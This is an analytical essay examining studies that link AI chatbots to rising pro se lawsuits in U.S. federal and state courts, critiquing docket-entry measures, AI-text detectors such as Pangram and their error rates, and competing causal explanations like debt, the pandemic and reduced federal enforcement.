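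Entries per case could have risen for several reasons besides longer disputes. One is that pro se cases now more often involve a plaintiff without a lawyer. The share of pro se cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 19% to 9%, but this can't explain much of the increase. If those cases averaged ten fewer entries than the others, the shift would add only one entry to the overall average.

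A small number of very busy cases could explain much more of the increase. If one case in ten gained 64 entries and the other nine gained none, the average would rise by the same 6.4. Shah and Levy report averages without medians, so the typical pro se case may have changed very little. Some of the increase could also reflect earlier filing. A plaintiff who uses AI to write a motion in month five instead of month eight raises the 180-day count but not the case's total number of entries. Shah and Levy plan to examine whether filings now follow each other more quickly.

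### How much Vermont matters

Vermont's immigration petitions count as complex and barely affect the national totals, but they could account for much of the growth in complex cases. Vermont's court is probably one of the 54 courts, since it is on Free Law Project's list of full feeds. It had 1,018 pro se cases in FY2025, or about 255 a quarter. Averaged over the 54 courts, that is 4.7 cases per court each quarter, roughly half of the 9.6 additional complex cases per court.

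The court may have received somewhat fewer than 255 pro se immigration petitions in the second quarter of 2025. According to PacerMonitor, its civil case numbers reached 405 on 17 April and 504 on 16 May, or about 100 new cases a month, including cases with lawyers. If 200 to 255 of that quarter's cases were pro se immigration petitions, complex pro se cases in the other courts rose by about 40% to 50%. That would restore part of the contrast with simple cases, which rose by nearly 90%, but Shah and Levy would still need to explain a substantial increase in complex cases.

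Vermont may also have kept down the complex group's entries per case. People who sue over a delayed application often drop the case once the agency acts, so these cases can be short. One such case in Vermont, in which the plaintiff had a lawyer, ended after eight weeks and about seven entries (Docket Alarm, *Al Shanwah v. Zuchowski et al*, 2024). If Vermont's pro se petitions averaged ten entries, the remaining complex cases would have averaged nearly 22, up from 19. A single case can't establish the average, but one court's unusual caseload could partly explain the apparent lack of change in complex cases. Shah and Levy say that excluding Vermont leaves every result qualitatively unchanged, but the figures they show without it are for case counts and shares. They could settle the question by publishing the docket figures without Vermont.

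### Entries are not hours

The published totals also do not show who created each entry. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* attributed the 158% increase to pro se plaintiffs, but the count includes entries by defendants, judges and clerks. Shah told Law360 Pulse, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that there were more motions in each case and perhaps more pages. The paper does not report motions or pages separately. A plaintiff's motion usually leads to a response and an order, so one motion can produce three entries.

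The judiciary has its own method for converting court events into judges' time. The *2003-2004 District Court Case-Weighting Study* (Krafka and Lombard, 2005) combined how often each kind of event occurred with how long judges needed for it. For civil rights cases outside employment and voting, the Federal Judicial Center's *Final Time Estimates and Adjustment Percentages* allowed 480 minutes for a summary judgment order, 60 for a discovery order and 45 for most routine orders. It allowed no separate time for parties' filings, and the time a judge spent reading them presumably counted toward the order that followed.

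The average simple pro se case gained about eight entries. By these estimates, eight routine orders would take a judge six hours, while one routine order and seven filings and notices would take 45 minutes. The estimates are two decades old, and the judiciary adopted new case weights in March 2016, according to U.S. Courts' *Table X-1A*, but the range still shows that the number of entries is a poor measure of the work involved.

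The official workload statistics do not measure how much activity an individual case generates. They weight each case by its type, from 0.10 for a defaulted student loan to 12.89 for a death-penalty habeas case, according to U.S. Courts, so a case gets no extra weight if the plaintiff files twenty motions. The weights also measure only judges' time, and much of the work on pro se cases falls to staff. In October 2026, for example, the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont advertised in *News & Announcements* for a temporary law clerk to research and draft for its judges in these cases.

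## Measuring AI-written text in complaints

Shah and Levy ran 1,600 federal complaints through a commercial AI detector, because case counts and docket entries can't show whether anyone used AI to write a complaint. The detector flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 66 of the 800 from 2023 to early 2026. Detector error can't easily explain so steep a rise. The 18% figure for early 2026 is less reliable, because it comes from only 200 complaints, many of them probably written by lawyers, and Shah and Levy did not test how much AI writing the detector misses.

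### Two hundred complaints a year

For each calendar year from 2019 to 2026, Shah and Levy picked a random day and then a random civil case from that day in the CourtListener archive. They took the first document under docket entry 1, which is almost always the complaint. They kept it if the docket described it as a complaint or petition, the case was not a prisoner's, and the file had at least 500 characters of text. They repeated this until they had 200 complaints for the year.

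The 500-character minimum may have disproportionately excluded complaints from people without lawyers. They file most handwritten complaints, and if software cannot read the handwriting, the file contains almost no text and falls below the minimum.

Shah and Levy then removed the header that PACER adds to each file and sent the full complaint to Pangram, an AI-text detector. Its maker, Pangram Labs, had given them access. They counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram returned a probability above zero that AI had generated its contents.

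| Year of complaint | Hits | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 1 of 800 | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.7% |
| 2023 | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 2024 | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 1.7% to 7.0% |
| 2025 | 21 of 200 | 10.5% | 7.0% to 15.5% |
| Early 2026 | 36 of 200 | 18.0% | 13.3% to 23.9% |

The last column uses the Wilson method, as Shah and Levy do for the error bars in their chart. For a share *p* in a sample of *n*, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

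[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.18 and *n* = 200, the midpoint is 18.6% and the margin is 5.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 13% to 24%. This interval accounts for random sampling error but not for detector errors or gaps in the archive.

The two hits in 2023 are too few to distinguish that year from the years before ChatGPT. The increase from 2025 to early 2026 is probably real, since a gap that large would appear only about 3% of the time if the true rate had not changed.

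### What the 18% covers

The Decoder reported that lawsuits without lawyers had nearly doubled and immediately added that "one in five complaints now contains AI-generated text". A reader could easily assume that those complaints came from people without lawyers. In its criticism of the paper, Georgetown Law wrongly described all 1,600 documents as filings by self-represented people.

The sample mixes complaints by lawyers with complaints by people suing without a lawyer, and Shah and Levy do not report how many there were of each. In Cohen-Sasson's data, plaintiffs without lawyers brought 22.3% of non-prisoner cases in the summer of 2025. At that rate, they would have filed about 45 of the 200 complaints. The archive under-represents them, so the real number was probably lower. If it was 20, lawyers wrote at least 16 of the 36 flagged complaints, even if Pangram flagged all 20 of theirs.

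Shah and Levy argue that the true share across all federal complaints is higher than 18% if people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do. The only reason they could think of for the archive to contain too many self-represented complaints after ChatGPT's release was that chatbots might be telling users to upload their drafts or install the archive's browser extension. They informally tried several popular chatbots and could not get any to do this. Another possible reason is that complaints that read like a chatbot's work attract curious journalists and lawyers, whose visits would add the complaints to the archive.

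The figure also counts complaints that contain even a little AI text. The current version of the detector, Pangram 4, estimates what fractions of a text are AI-written, AI-assisted and human. To compare detectors, *IdeaLens* (2026) followed Pangram's technical report and counted a text as AI only if the AI-written fraction plus half the AI-assisted fraction was at least 0.5. A complaint that is one-tenth AI-written and two-tenths AI-assisted would score 0.2 and count as human under that rule, but Shah and Levy's rule would presumably count it as AI. Their 18% may therefore include plaintiffs who wrote most of the complaint themselves and asked a chatbot for a paragraph. Even if a chatbot wrote the whole complaint, the plaintiff might have sued anyway.

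### How a detector reaches a verdict

Pangram is a neural network classifier that its developers trained on examples of human and AI writing until it could tell them apart. It works only from patterns in a document's text and has no record of who wrote it.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an open alternative whose arithmetic a person can follow. Each feature of the text counts as evidence for AI or human authorship, and the detector adds these contributions to a fixed constant to get the document's score. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the detector labels the document "AI".

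Where the developers put that boundary determines how often the detector labels human writing as AI (a false positive) and AI writing as human (a false negative). Lowering the boundary catches more AI text but also flags more human writing.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured both kinds of error for Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and the open-source detector RoBERTa. They used a large collection of human and AI text that varied in topic, length and AI model. Pangram made almost no errors of either kind, and it remained largely accurate on passages of under 50 words and on text that a "humanizer" such as StealthGPT had rewritten to evade detection. The other detectors were less consistent on both kinds of text.

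Jabarian and Imas also compared the detectors under a limit on false positives, since a school or court might tolerate only so many false accusations. When at most one human text in 200 could be wrongly flagged, only Pangram still caught AI text reliably. Shah and Levy cite the study for a false-negative rate of 0.5% to 3.8%, depending on the AI model and the boundary. Jabarian and Imas declare no financial conflicts of interest.

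### Testing the objections

Georgetown Law considers that study weak evidence because Pangram is proprietary and the study did not include legal text. Complaints repeat stock phrases and follow a fixed order, so a detector trained on few of them could plausibly mistake formulaic human writing for AI-written text.

Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, when almost nobody could have used a chatbot to write them. Even at the top of its confidence interval, 0.7%, the false-positive rate would produce one or two false hits in a sample of 200, compared with the 36 hits that Shah and Levy found. The rate was this low even though they counted any positive probability as a hit, which should make false positives more common. Outsiders can see how Pangram handles these older complaints without knowing how it works. But the company can change its model at any time, and the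 paper does not name the version used, so other researchers may struggle to reproduce the exact figures.

The older complaints cannot show how much AI writing Pangram misses, because they contain almost none. That matters because a researcher can correct the flagged share for both kinds of error:

true share = (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

Here *f* is the false-positive rate and *d* is the share of AI-written complaints that the detector catches. If Pangram catches 96% of them, as the highest false-negative rate from Jabarian and Imas suggests, the true share of AI-written complaints in early 2026 was 18.6%. If it catches half, the true share was about 36%.

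Recent tests on specialized writing make the lower detection rate plausible. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of AI-written mathematics, found that Pangram 4 caught only 32.4% of AI-written proofs in text extracted from PDFs, even with "mixed" verdicts counted as AI. If Pangram caught the same share of AI-written complaints, Shah and Levy's 18% would imply a true share of 55%. That figure illustrates the uncertainty and is not an estimate, because complaints are much closer to ordinary prose than proofs are and have few formulas for the extraction software to garble. Still, the evidence suggests that Pangram is more likely to undercount AI text in complaints than to overcount it.

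Georgetown Law also cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged the writing of non-native English speakers. The older complaints are weaker evidence about this bias, because lawyers probably wrote most of them. If 40 of the 800 came from non-native speakers without lawyers and Pangram flagged none of those, its false-positive rate for such writers could still be as high as 7%. If such writers also filed 20 of the 200 complaints in the 2026 sample, that rate would add only one or two false positives, too few to explain the rise. The bias could still distort a study of self-represented people alone, particularly in immigration cases.

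Editing and paraphrasing mostly lead to undercounting. Georgetown Law mentions a study in which detection accuracy fell from 70.3% to 4.6% after the AI text was paraphrased. The StealthGPT results suggest that Pangram detects altered text more reliably, but Jabarian and Imas did not test complaints that a plaintiff and a chatbot had revised in turns. Shah and Levy's rule helps with such mixed documents because one recognizable AI passage is enough to flag a complaint.

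A detector can be accurate enough to estimate the share of filings that contain AI-written text but not to prove that a particular person used AI. A tool with a false-positive rate of one in 200 would wrongly flag about 500 of 100,000 human-written filings. Koebler (2026), in *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys*, reported that government lawyers had already cited Pangram's results in court to argue that particular opponents used AI. In one Texas case they accused the other side of "defense by ChatGPT". The defense lawyers acknowledged using AI tools under time pressure, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), so the case did little to test the detector.

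### Cohen-Sasson's text measure

Cohen-Sasson measured features of the text directly instead of using a commercial detector. The study covers 12,842 complaints, also from CourtListener, that people without lawyers filed from FY2018 to FY2025. All were in civil rights or other statutory cases, the two types in which self-representation had grown most.

The measure combines three features:

- **Sentence length.** AI prose tends to have sentences of similar length, so a low standard deviation counts as a sign of AI.
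- **Marker words.** Some words are much more common in AI writing than in human writing. "Delve" is the best-known example.
- **Lexical diversity.** AI prose tends to repeat words less. The measure is the moving-average type-token ratio, the share of different words in a short stretch of text, averaged over every such stretch in the document. In "the dog saw the cat", four of the five words are different, so the ratio is 0.8.

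Cohen-Sasson ranked each complaint on three features, with 1 as the highest and most AI-like rank, and flagged complaints whose ranks added up to more than 2.25. For example, a complaint with ranks of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60 would score 2.35 and be flagged. The paper describes the score as an average, but it must be a sum, because an average of these ranks cannot exceed 1. A sum of 2.25 corresponds to an average rank of 0.75.

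Some people write like this without a chatbot. If the three features were unrelated, about 7% of complaints from before ChatGPT would score above 2.25 by chance, because (3 − 2.25)³ ÷ 6 is 0.07. Cohen-Sasson therefore subtracts the share of older complaints above the threshold from the share of newer ones. The difference is 13.9 percentage points for complaints that people wrote in their own format, 4.3 for those on court forms and 9.8 for the two together. If the measure works, the increase should be smaller for forms, because they leave less room for a chatbot's prose and their printed wording dilutes it.

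Subtracting the baseline corrects the overall rate but does not identify which complaints scored high by chance. If the baseline is about 7%, roughly a third of the post-ChatGPT free-form complaints that Cohen-Sasson flags would have exceeded the threshold without any AI. These false positives make comparisons between flagged and unflagged complaints, such as how their cases ended, less reliable.

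#### Four checks on the measure

Cohen-Sasson compared the quarterly rate of flagged free-form complaints with the number of weekly ChatGPT users and with Google searches for "AI". Both rank correlations were 0.94, but any two series that rise almost every quarter will have a rank correlation close to 1. A series unrelated to AI, such as household debt, might have correlated nearly as strongly.

The individual features also moved in the expected directions in free-form complaints. Variation in sentence length fell by 5.8%, marker words became 5.8% more common, and lexical diversity rose by 1.0%. Changes this small could have other causes, such as a new group of better-educated plaintiffs with wider vocabularies.

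How often the features occurred together is more convincing evidence. Before ChatGPT, 2.08% of complaints were in the most AI-like quarter on all three features, 1.33 times the rate expected by chance. Afterward, 8.31% were, or 2.60 times the rate expected by chance. Those figures imply that a typical feature reached the old top quarter in about 32% of newer complaints, up from 25%. So each feature became only somewhat more common, but the three increasingly appeared together. AI drafting would have that effect, and a general drift in how people write would be less likely to.

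The result does not depend on the exact threshold. The net increase is 15.4% with a threshold of 2.00 and 10.3% with 2.50.

None of these checks used complaints known to be AI-written, so they support the claim that the text changed but don't show how much AI use the measure catches. Cohen-Sasson expects the measure to miss people who used a chatbot for research, translation or light editing.

The flagged free-form complaints also cite law more often, with a median of 6.01 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.40 in unflagged ones. On court forms, flagged complaints have fewer citations, at 4.44 compared with 5.79. The free-form result is consistent with chatbots' tendency to supply citations readily, but extra citations do not make a case stronger.

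### The Stanford study of state courts

Stanford researchers found a way to test detectors on real court documents that AI had almost certainly helped to write. Their study, *Detection Objection*, covers complaints in four state courts. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and RegLab announced the results in November 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, the researchers started with filings that cite nonexistent court decisions. Chatbots often invent a case name, reporter volume and page number, which people rarely do. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has kept a public database of such incidents since April 2025.

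The researchers combined these filings with control documents to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket. It includes nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had identified fake citations, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). Stanford HAI reports that the detectors Pangram and EditLens either failed on this material or needed extensive tuning. These results are much worse than those Jabarian and Imas found on general text, and they are the most direct evidence that legal writing causes detectors to miss AI.

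One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara County complaints from 2026, depending on how the researchers configured it. Shah and Levy also had to choose a setting, and a different one would have changed their figure. They are unlikely to have chosen one near the 98% end, because their detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, and a setting that flags nearly everything from 2026 would probably flag many older complaints too.

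The Stanford researchers developed a method called ScoreMix to avoid relying on one arbitrary setting. It uses detector scores to estimate how many of a court's filings look more like those with fabricated citations than like filings from before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI describes the estimates as conservative.

In Santa Clara County, the share of complaints with signs of AI rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) also reports a share of more than a third for Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026, excluding debt collection cases.

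Focal News reports that in Santa Clara, signs of AI appeared in 19% of complaints by people without lawyers in 2024 and 72% in 2026. Among complaints by lawyers, the share was about a third. The overall rate was not far above the lawyers' rate, so people without lawyers wrote only a small part of the complaints in the study. Most of the complaints with signs of AI therefore probably came from lawyers, even though people without lawyers were about twice as likely to use AI.

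The benchmark is biased toward careless AI use, because filings with fabricated citations come from people who did not check what the chatbot wrote. Someone who used AI carefully and rewrote the draft may produce a complaint that looks nothing like these filings, and ScoreMix would then miss it. The method could also overcount. If people without lawyers wrote many of the benchmark filings, a detector tuned on them might partly detect lay writing style, which would inflate the 72%. The control documents should prevent this if they include enough older filings by people without lawyers. The speed of the increase is also reassuring, because laypeople's writing style is unlikely to have changed that much in two years.

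### Why the rates differ

| Study | Complaints | Period | What counts as AI | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Levy | Federal, with and without lawyers | Early 2026 | Any positive probability from Pangram | 18% |
| Cohen-Sasson | Federal, without lawyers, free-form, two types of case | December 2022 to September 2025 | Text score above 2.25, minus the rate before ChatGPT | 13.9% |
| Stanford | Santa Clara County, excluding debt collection | 2026 | Closer to filings with fake citations than to filings from before ChatGPT | More than a third overall, 72% without lawyers |

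Over roughly the same period, the rate was higher in Cohen-Sasson's study of people without lawyers than in Shah and Levy's study, and it was also higher for people without lawyers in Santa Clara. The first two rates seem to suggest the opposite because Cohen-Sasson's 13.9% is an average over almost three years, and hardly any complaints from the first year contained detectable AI text. Shah and Levy's study flagged 30 of its 600 complaints from 2023 to 2025, a rate of 5%. The size of the gap means little, because one study counts any trace of AI that Pangram finds and the other counts a document only if it looks unusual as a whole.

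Much of the gap between 13.9% and 72% is also due to timing. Cohen-Sasson's regional rates for free-form complaints, with no baseline subtracted, range from 33.3% in the Tenth Circuit (a group of federal courts in Colorado, Utah and nearby states) to 14.9% in the Ninth, which includes California. The Stanford rate for people without lawyers in Santa Clara was 19% in 2024, in the middle of the period Cohen-Sasson studied. Most of the increase to 72% came later, and no one has yet published a federal rate for 2026 that counts only people without lawyers.

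## Whether AI caused the increase

Shah and Levy claim that the increase in lawsuits without lawyers is hard to explain unless AI played some part, but they "do not claim to identify a causal effect." Every internet user gained access to each new chatbot at once, so the researchers had no group without access to study and could only compare the courts with their own past.

The researchers sometimes claim more than the evidence supports. The MIT-USC study's conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven", and Shah told Law360 Pulse that the results are really only consistent with a general-purpose technology. Cohen-Sasson, whose paper says its models do not identify AI as the cause, told the same outlet that "it has to be something to do with the emergence of AI." AI probably explains part of the growth in FY2024 and FY2025, but much of the growth in FY2023 may have had another cause, and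 nobody has measured AI's share of the total.

### What the pattern rules out

Shah and Levy base their argument on four observations. Self-representation rose after capable chatbots appeared, it rose in nearly every state, it rose most in case types where writing the documents is a large part of the work, and AI-written text turned up in complaints over the same years.

The spread across states makes a local cause unlikely, but a recession or a change in federal policy would also reach every state at once.

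The presence of AI-written text in complaints can't rule out other explanations for the increase, such as a demographic shift or a change in legal-aid funding, although Shah and Levy ran the detector partly for that purpose. People who would have sued anyway may now draft their complaints with a chatbot, which would increase the amount of AI text without changing the number of lawsuits.

### Hiring a lawyer, suing alone or staying out

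Shah and Levy's economic model shows how AI could raise the numbers. A lawyer's value to a person, *V*, which the person weighs against the price, *p*, has two parts:

*V* = (expected result with a lawyer − expected result alone) + cost of the effort the lawyer saves

AI improves the result people can expect alone and reduces the effort, so *V* falls by some amount *a*.

Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000. A dismissed engineer expects to recover $30,000 with a lawyer or $18,000 alone, and suing alone would take effort she values at $3,000. A lawyer is therefore worth $12,000 + $3,000 = $15,000 to her, so she hires one. A chatbot then raises what she expects to recover alone to $22,000 and cuts her effort to $1,000. A lawyer is now worth $8,000 + $1,000 = $9,000 to her, which is less than the fee, so she sues alone. In this example, *a* is $6,000.

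A tenant with a smaller claim expects to recover $8,000 with a lawyer, or $2,000 alone, which would take $3,000 worth of effort. He would lose $2,000 by hiring the lawyer and $1,000 by suing alone, so he doesn't sue. The same help from a chatbot adds $4,000 to his expected recovery and saves him $2,000 of effort. He now expects to gain $5,000 by suing alone, so he sues.

The paper's formula for the change in the pro se share, *F(p + a)* − *F(p)*, covers people for whom a lawyer used to be worth the price and no longer is. That includes the engineer but not the tenant, for whom a lawyer was never worth $10,000. The people it covers would already have sued with a lawyer, although Shah and Levy describe them as those who "enter". The model allows for new plaintiffs, but the formula leaves them out, and they seem to account for most of the increase.

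The share of cases filed without a lawyer can rise because people who would have hired lawyers now sue alone, or because people who would not have sued now do so without a lawyer. If 110 of 1,000 cases were originally filed without a lawyer, the share would reach 16.8% if 58 plaintiffs dropped their lawyers, or if about 70 new plaintiffs sued alone. The number of lawyer-filed cases would fall by 6.5% in the first scenario and stay the same in the second. The actual number has barely changed, which favors the second explanation.

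Cohen-Sasson found that, among free-form complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, 79.4% of those with an AI-like text score came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2% of the rest. Some of these plaintiffs may have sued before in other courts or over other matters, since the sample covers only about 12,000 complaints. Still, the result suggests that the AI-like complaints aren't mainly from a few habitual litigants using chatbots to file more lawsuits. Shah and Levy's unpublished check of plaintiffs' last names also suggests that repeat filing contributes little to the increase.

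The model helps explain how AI could increase lawsuits, but it doesn't test whether AI did. If lawyers raised their price by $6,000 and nobody had a chatbot, the pro se share would still rise from *F(p)* to *F(p + a)*. A larger grievance could also bring the tenant to court without AI.

### How much the case types prove

Shah and Levy treat the contrast between their simple and complex categories as a sign of AI's influence. Part of any such contrast comes from differences in the categories' starting shares. If every category's pro se share grew by half, for whatever reason, a category that started at 20% would gain 10 percentage points, while one that started at 5% would gain 2.5.

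In the study's figures, the pro se share grew by roughly a third in both groups. Any cause that raised self-representation by that proportion everywhere would have produced nearly the whole contrast between the groups, and that cause could be something other than AI.

Cohen-Sasson's narrower categories are more informative because their shares grew by different proportions. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers grew by about a quarter in civil rights cases, from 28%, and by about three-quarters in other statutory cases, from 11%. It barely moved in intellectual property cases. Even if only 2% of intellectual property plaintiffs had started without a lawyer, growth of half would have added a full percentage point, but Cohen-Sasson found an increase of only 0.14 points. Chatbots that can draft a discrimination complaint but not run a patent case would produce that gap, but so would another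 cause that affected ordinary consumers and workers more than inventors and companies.

The share of plaintiffs without lawyers fell in Social Security appeals, which fits the AI explanation badly. The judiciary publishes a complaint form for these appeals, and a chatbot should make it easier for a layperson to start one. Cohen-Sasson suggests that the money at stake and the availability of lawyers may matter as much as drafting. Lawyers commonly take these cases for a share of the back benefits, so claimants have less reason to represent themselves.

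### A steeper slope but no jump

Cohen-Sasson tested the timing with an interrupted time series, a method that fits one straight line to the data before an event and allows the line to jump or change slope afterward. In a standard version of the model, the pro se share in quarter *t* is:

share = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃*D*(*t* − *t*₀)

Here *t*₀ is the quarter of ChatGPT's release, and *D* is 0 before it and 1 after. The jump is *b*₂ and the change in slope is *b*₃.

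The estimated jump was 1.09 percentage points, with a *p*-value of 0.171. If there had been no jump, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 17% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a jump. The evidence for a change in slope was much stronger. The estimated change was 0.729 points a quarter (*p* < 0.001), or 0.727 after allowing for the pandemic. Before ChatGPT, the share had risen by less than a tenth of a point a year. By September 2025, when the data end, the model's estimate of the share was about eight points above the earlier trend.

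Gradual adoption of chatbots would produce this shape. Few people would have thought to sue with a chatbot in December 2022, and the early chatbots were poor at law. OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Users then had to discover what it could do and tell others, as the immigration applicants in Vermont did.

Any other trend that began around 2022 and kept growing, such as rising consumer debt, would give the same result. The test also fixes the turning point at ChatGPT's release. If the share had stayed flat until 2024 and then climbed fast, a line hinged at the end of 2022 would still show a significantly steeper slope. The official share followed roughly that pattern, although mass litigation probably hid some growth in FY2023. A better test would estimate the turning point from the data and check whether other dates, such as 2021 or early 2024, fit equally well.

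Cohen-Sasson also checked whether a changing mix of courts and case types could explain the increase. Based on the published shares, the unadjusted odds that a lawsuit's plaintiff had no lawyer rose by a factor of 1.60. Adjusting for district and case type reduced that factor to 1.36. The changing mix therefore explains a good deal of the increase, but most of it remains. The adjustment could also hide some of AI's effect. If chatbots lead people to file civil rights suits in particular, those suits become a larger share of the docket, and the adjustment removes the effect of that growth from the estimate.

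### Whether AI text and new cases rose together

If AI drafting caused the increase, there should be enough AI-written complaints to account for the additional cases, and in 2023 there may not have been. Pro se cases rose by about 5,000 in FY2023, or 2.1% of all non-prisoner filings, but Shah and Levy's detector flagged only 1% of that year's complaints. The sample had only 200 complaints, so the true rate could have been as high as 3.6%. AI may still have contributed, but it is unlikely to explain most of that year's growth. The same doubt applies to the significant immediate jump Cohen-Sasson found in other statutory cases, because almost nobody was filing AI-written complaints yet.

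By 2025, the figures are consistent with AI having caused the increase. The additional pro se cases since FY2022 made up 7.8% of all filings in FY2025, and the detector flagged 10.5% of complaints that year. Lawyers wrote some of the flagged complaints, but the detector probably also missed some that pro se plaintiffs wrote with AI.

Comparing circuits is another rough check. Cohen-Sasson gives the share of free-form complaints with AI-like text for seven federal circuits, and Shah and Levy list the growth in pro se cases by district. The last column of the table below compares the number of FY2025 cases in each circuit's listed districts with the sum of those districts' highest yearly counts from FY2008 to FY2022.

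| Circuit | Complaints with AI-like text | Pro se cases in FY2025 against earlier peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth | 33.3% | +35% |
| Fourth | 30.0% | +32% |
| First | 29.3% | +55% |
| D.C. | 29.1% | +112% |
| Eleventh | 24.7% | +48% |
| Sixth | 15.5% | +35% |
| Ninth | 14.9% | +18% |

Pro se cases grew by a combined 47% in the five circuits with the most AI-like text and by 23% in the other two. Without the District of Columbia, where people often sue the federal government, the first figure is 42%. This difference is what one would expect if AI were bringing in plaintiffs, but seven circuits is a very small sample. Pro se cases also grew as much in the Sixth Circuit as in the Tenth, though the Sixth had less than half the rate of AI-like text. The text rates cover only two types of case, and Cohen-Sasson did not subtract each circuit's pre-ChatGPT rate.

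### Debt and the pandemic

The most detailed criticism of the causal argument is a response by Jason Tashea, which Georgetown Law published on 8 July 2026. His newsletter carried the same response, according to Reletter's *JT/DL*. Law360 Pulse also quotes Tashea as a critic, so the two critiques are not independent. It identifies him as director of technology, data and knowledge management at the National Center for State Courts (NCSC). He previously held a fellowship on courts and AI at Georgetown Law, according to NCSC's *Jason Tashea*.

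Tashea accepts that people are using AI to write court filings, since "everyone is using AI to write everything". He asks whether AI leads to lawsuits that would not otherwise have been filed, and argues that no study has answered this. He writes that Shah and Levy conclude AI is driving the increase, which overstates their claim, although their wording elsewhere invites that reading. He also mistakenly treats the whole detector sample as self-represented. This makes the link between AI text and self-representation look more direct than it is, which works against his own argument.

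Tashea's first alternative explanation for the increase is financial hardship. Georgetown Law cites household debt of $18.8 trillion at the end of 2025, credit card balances of $1.28 trillion and rising delinquency among lower-income people. Tashea argues that creditors sue people who fall behind, and that someone who can't pay a $2,000 credit card bill can't afford a lawyer.

An increase in debt collection suits caused by economic hardship would mainly produce more defendants without lawyers, but almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs. Most debt collection suits are also filed in state courts. Hardship could still produce more plaintiffs, such as homeowners who sue to stop a foreclosure or workers who sue over losing their jobs and cannot pay a lawyer.

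Fee waiver data suggest that the poorest households were not the main source of the increase. According to Cohen-Sasson, the proportion of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after it. Combined with the average number of self-represented filings in each period, those rates imply that about three-quarters of the additional plaintiffs had no waiver. This weakens the hardship explanation but does not refute it, because many people under financial strain are not poor enough to qualify for a waiver.

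Tashea also argues that hardship explains the contrast between simple and complex cases. Patent and securities holders tend to be well off and can pay for lawyers, while people in consumer debt and foreclosure cases cannot. But Shah and Levy's complex group also includes disability benefit appeals and cases over unpaid overtime and car accidents, and the people in those cases are generally not rich.

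His argument about the pandemic is stronger. Filings had started to recover in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and some of the later growth could be a return to normal. In the Integrated Database, the pro se share fell from 14.09% in FY2019 to 12.48% in FY2021 and returned to 14.09% in FY2022, so by that measure the recovery was complete before ChatGPT. In the official counts, however, FY2022 still had about 3,400 fewer pro se cases than FY2019. That shortfall equals about two-thirds of the growth in FY2023 but less than a fifth of the growth to FY2025.

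A rebound can therefore explain much of the first year's increase, when complaints contained little AI text, but not why the numbers then rose far above their old level.

### The retreat of federal enforcement

The largest yearly increase came in FY2025, when pro se cases rose by about 10,000, and Tashea connects it to the change of administration in January 2025. Federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination cut back sharply. By October 2025, he writes, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation and lost 70% of its lawyers. If companies and officials face less risk of a federal suit, they may break the law more often, and the people they harm have to sue for themselves. A staff attorney at the federal court in Minnesota saw filings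 by non-prisoners rise by half from around March 2025, according to the New York Times article Tashea cites.

This explanation fits the kinds of cases that grew, such as civil rights and housing, and there is no obvious reason for AI adoption to have accelerated that month. But 48% of the increase since FY2022 had happened by the end of September 2024, before the election. Federal retreat should also have produced more suits by people with lawyers, since many civil rights and consumer laws make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal fees.

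The two possible causes can also work together. Vermont's immigration petitions depended on both years-long agency delays and an easy way to draft the papers. Without the delays, people would have had nothing to sue over, even with a good chatbot. Assigning each cause a separate percentage of the increase would leave out this interaction.

### The rise after 2008

Tashea's best historical point is that self-representation also grew after the financial crisis, when AI could not have been responsible. But he gives two very different figures for that growth. In the Georgetown response, he uses Shah and Levy's data to give a 42% increase between 2008 and 2012, with the share rising from 10% to 14%. In Law360 Pulse, he uses official court data to give an increase of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013.

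The choice of end year explains some of the difference, because a comparison that stops in 2013 misses the peak in FY2012. U.S. Courts' *Table C-13. Civil Pro Se And Non-Pro Se Filings, by District* lists 25,795 non-prisoner pro se cases in its FY2011 edition and 26,859 in its FY2012 edition. According to U.S. Courts, the number then fell to 24,708 in FY2013 and 24,274 in FY2014, when the share was 10.3%.

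That is not enough to reconcile the two figures. If the 13% is right, the official count was about 21,900 in FY2007 and rose by about 23% to its 2012 peak. For the rise to be 42%, the count would have had to fall by more than 13% in one year, to about 18,900 in FY2008. The larger figure more likely comes from the case-by-case records in the Integrated Database. The self-represented share in those records was roughly 14% in 2012, which agrees with the 13.8% that Gough and Taylor Poppe's *Unchanging Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court* reports, while the official table gives 12.0%.

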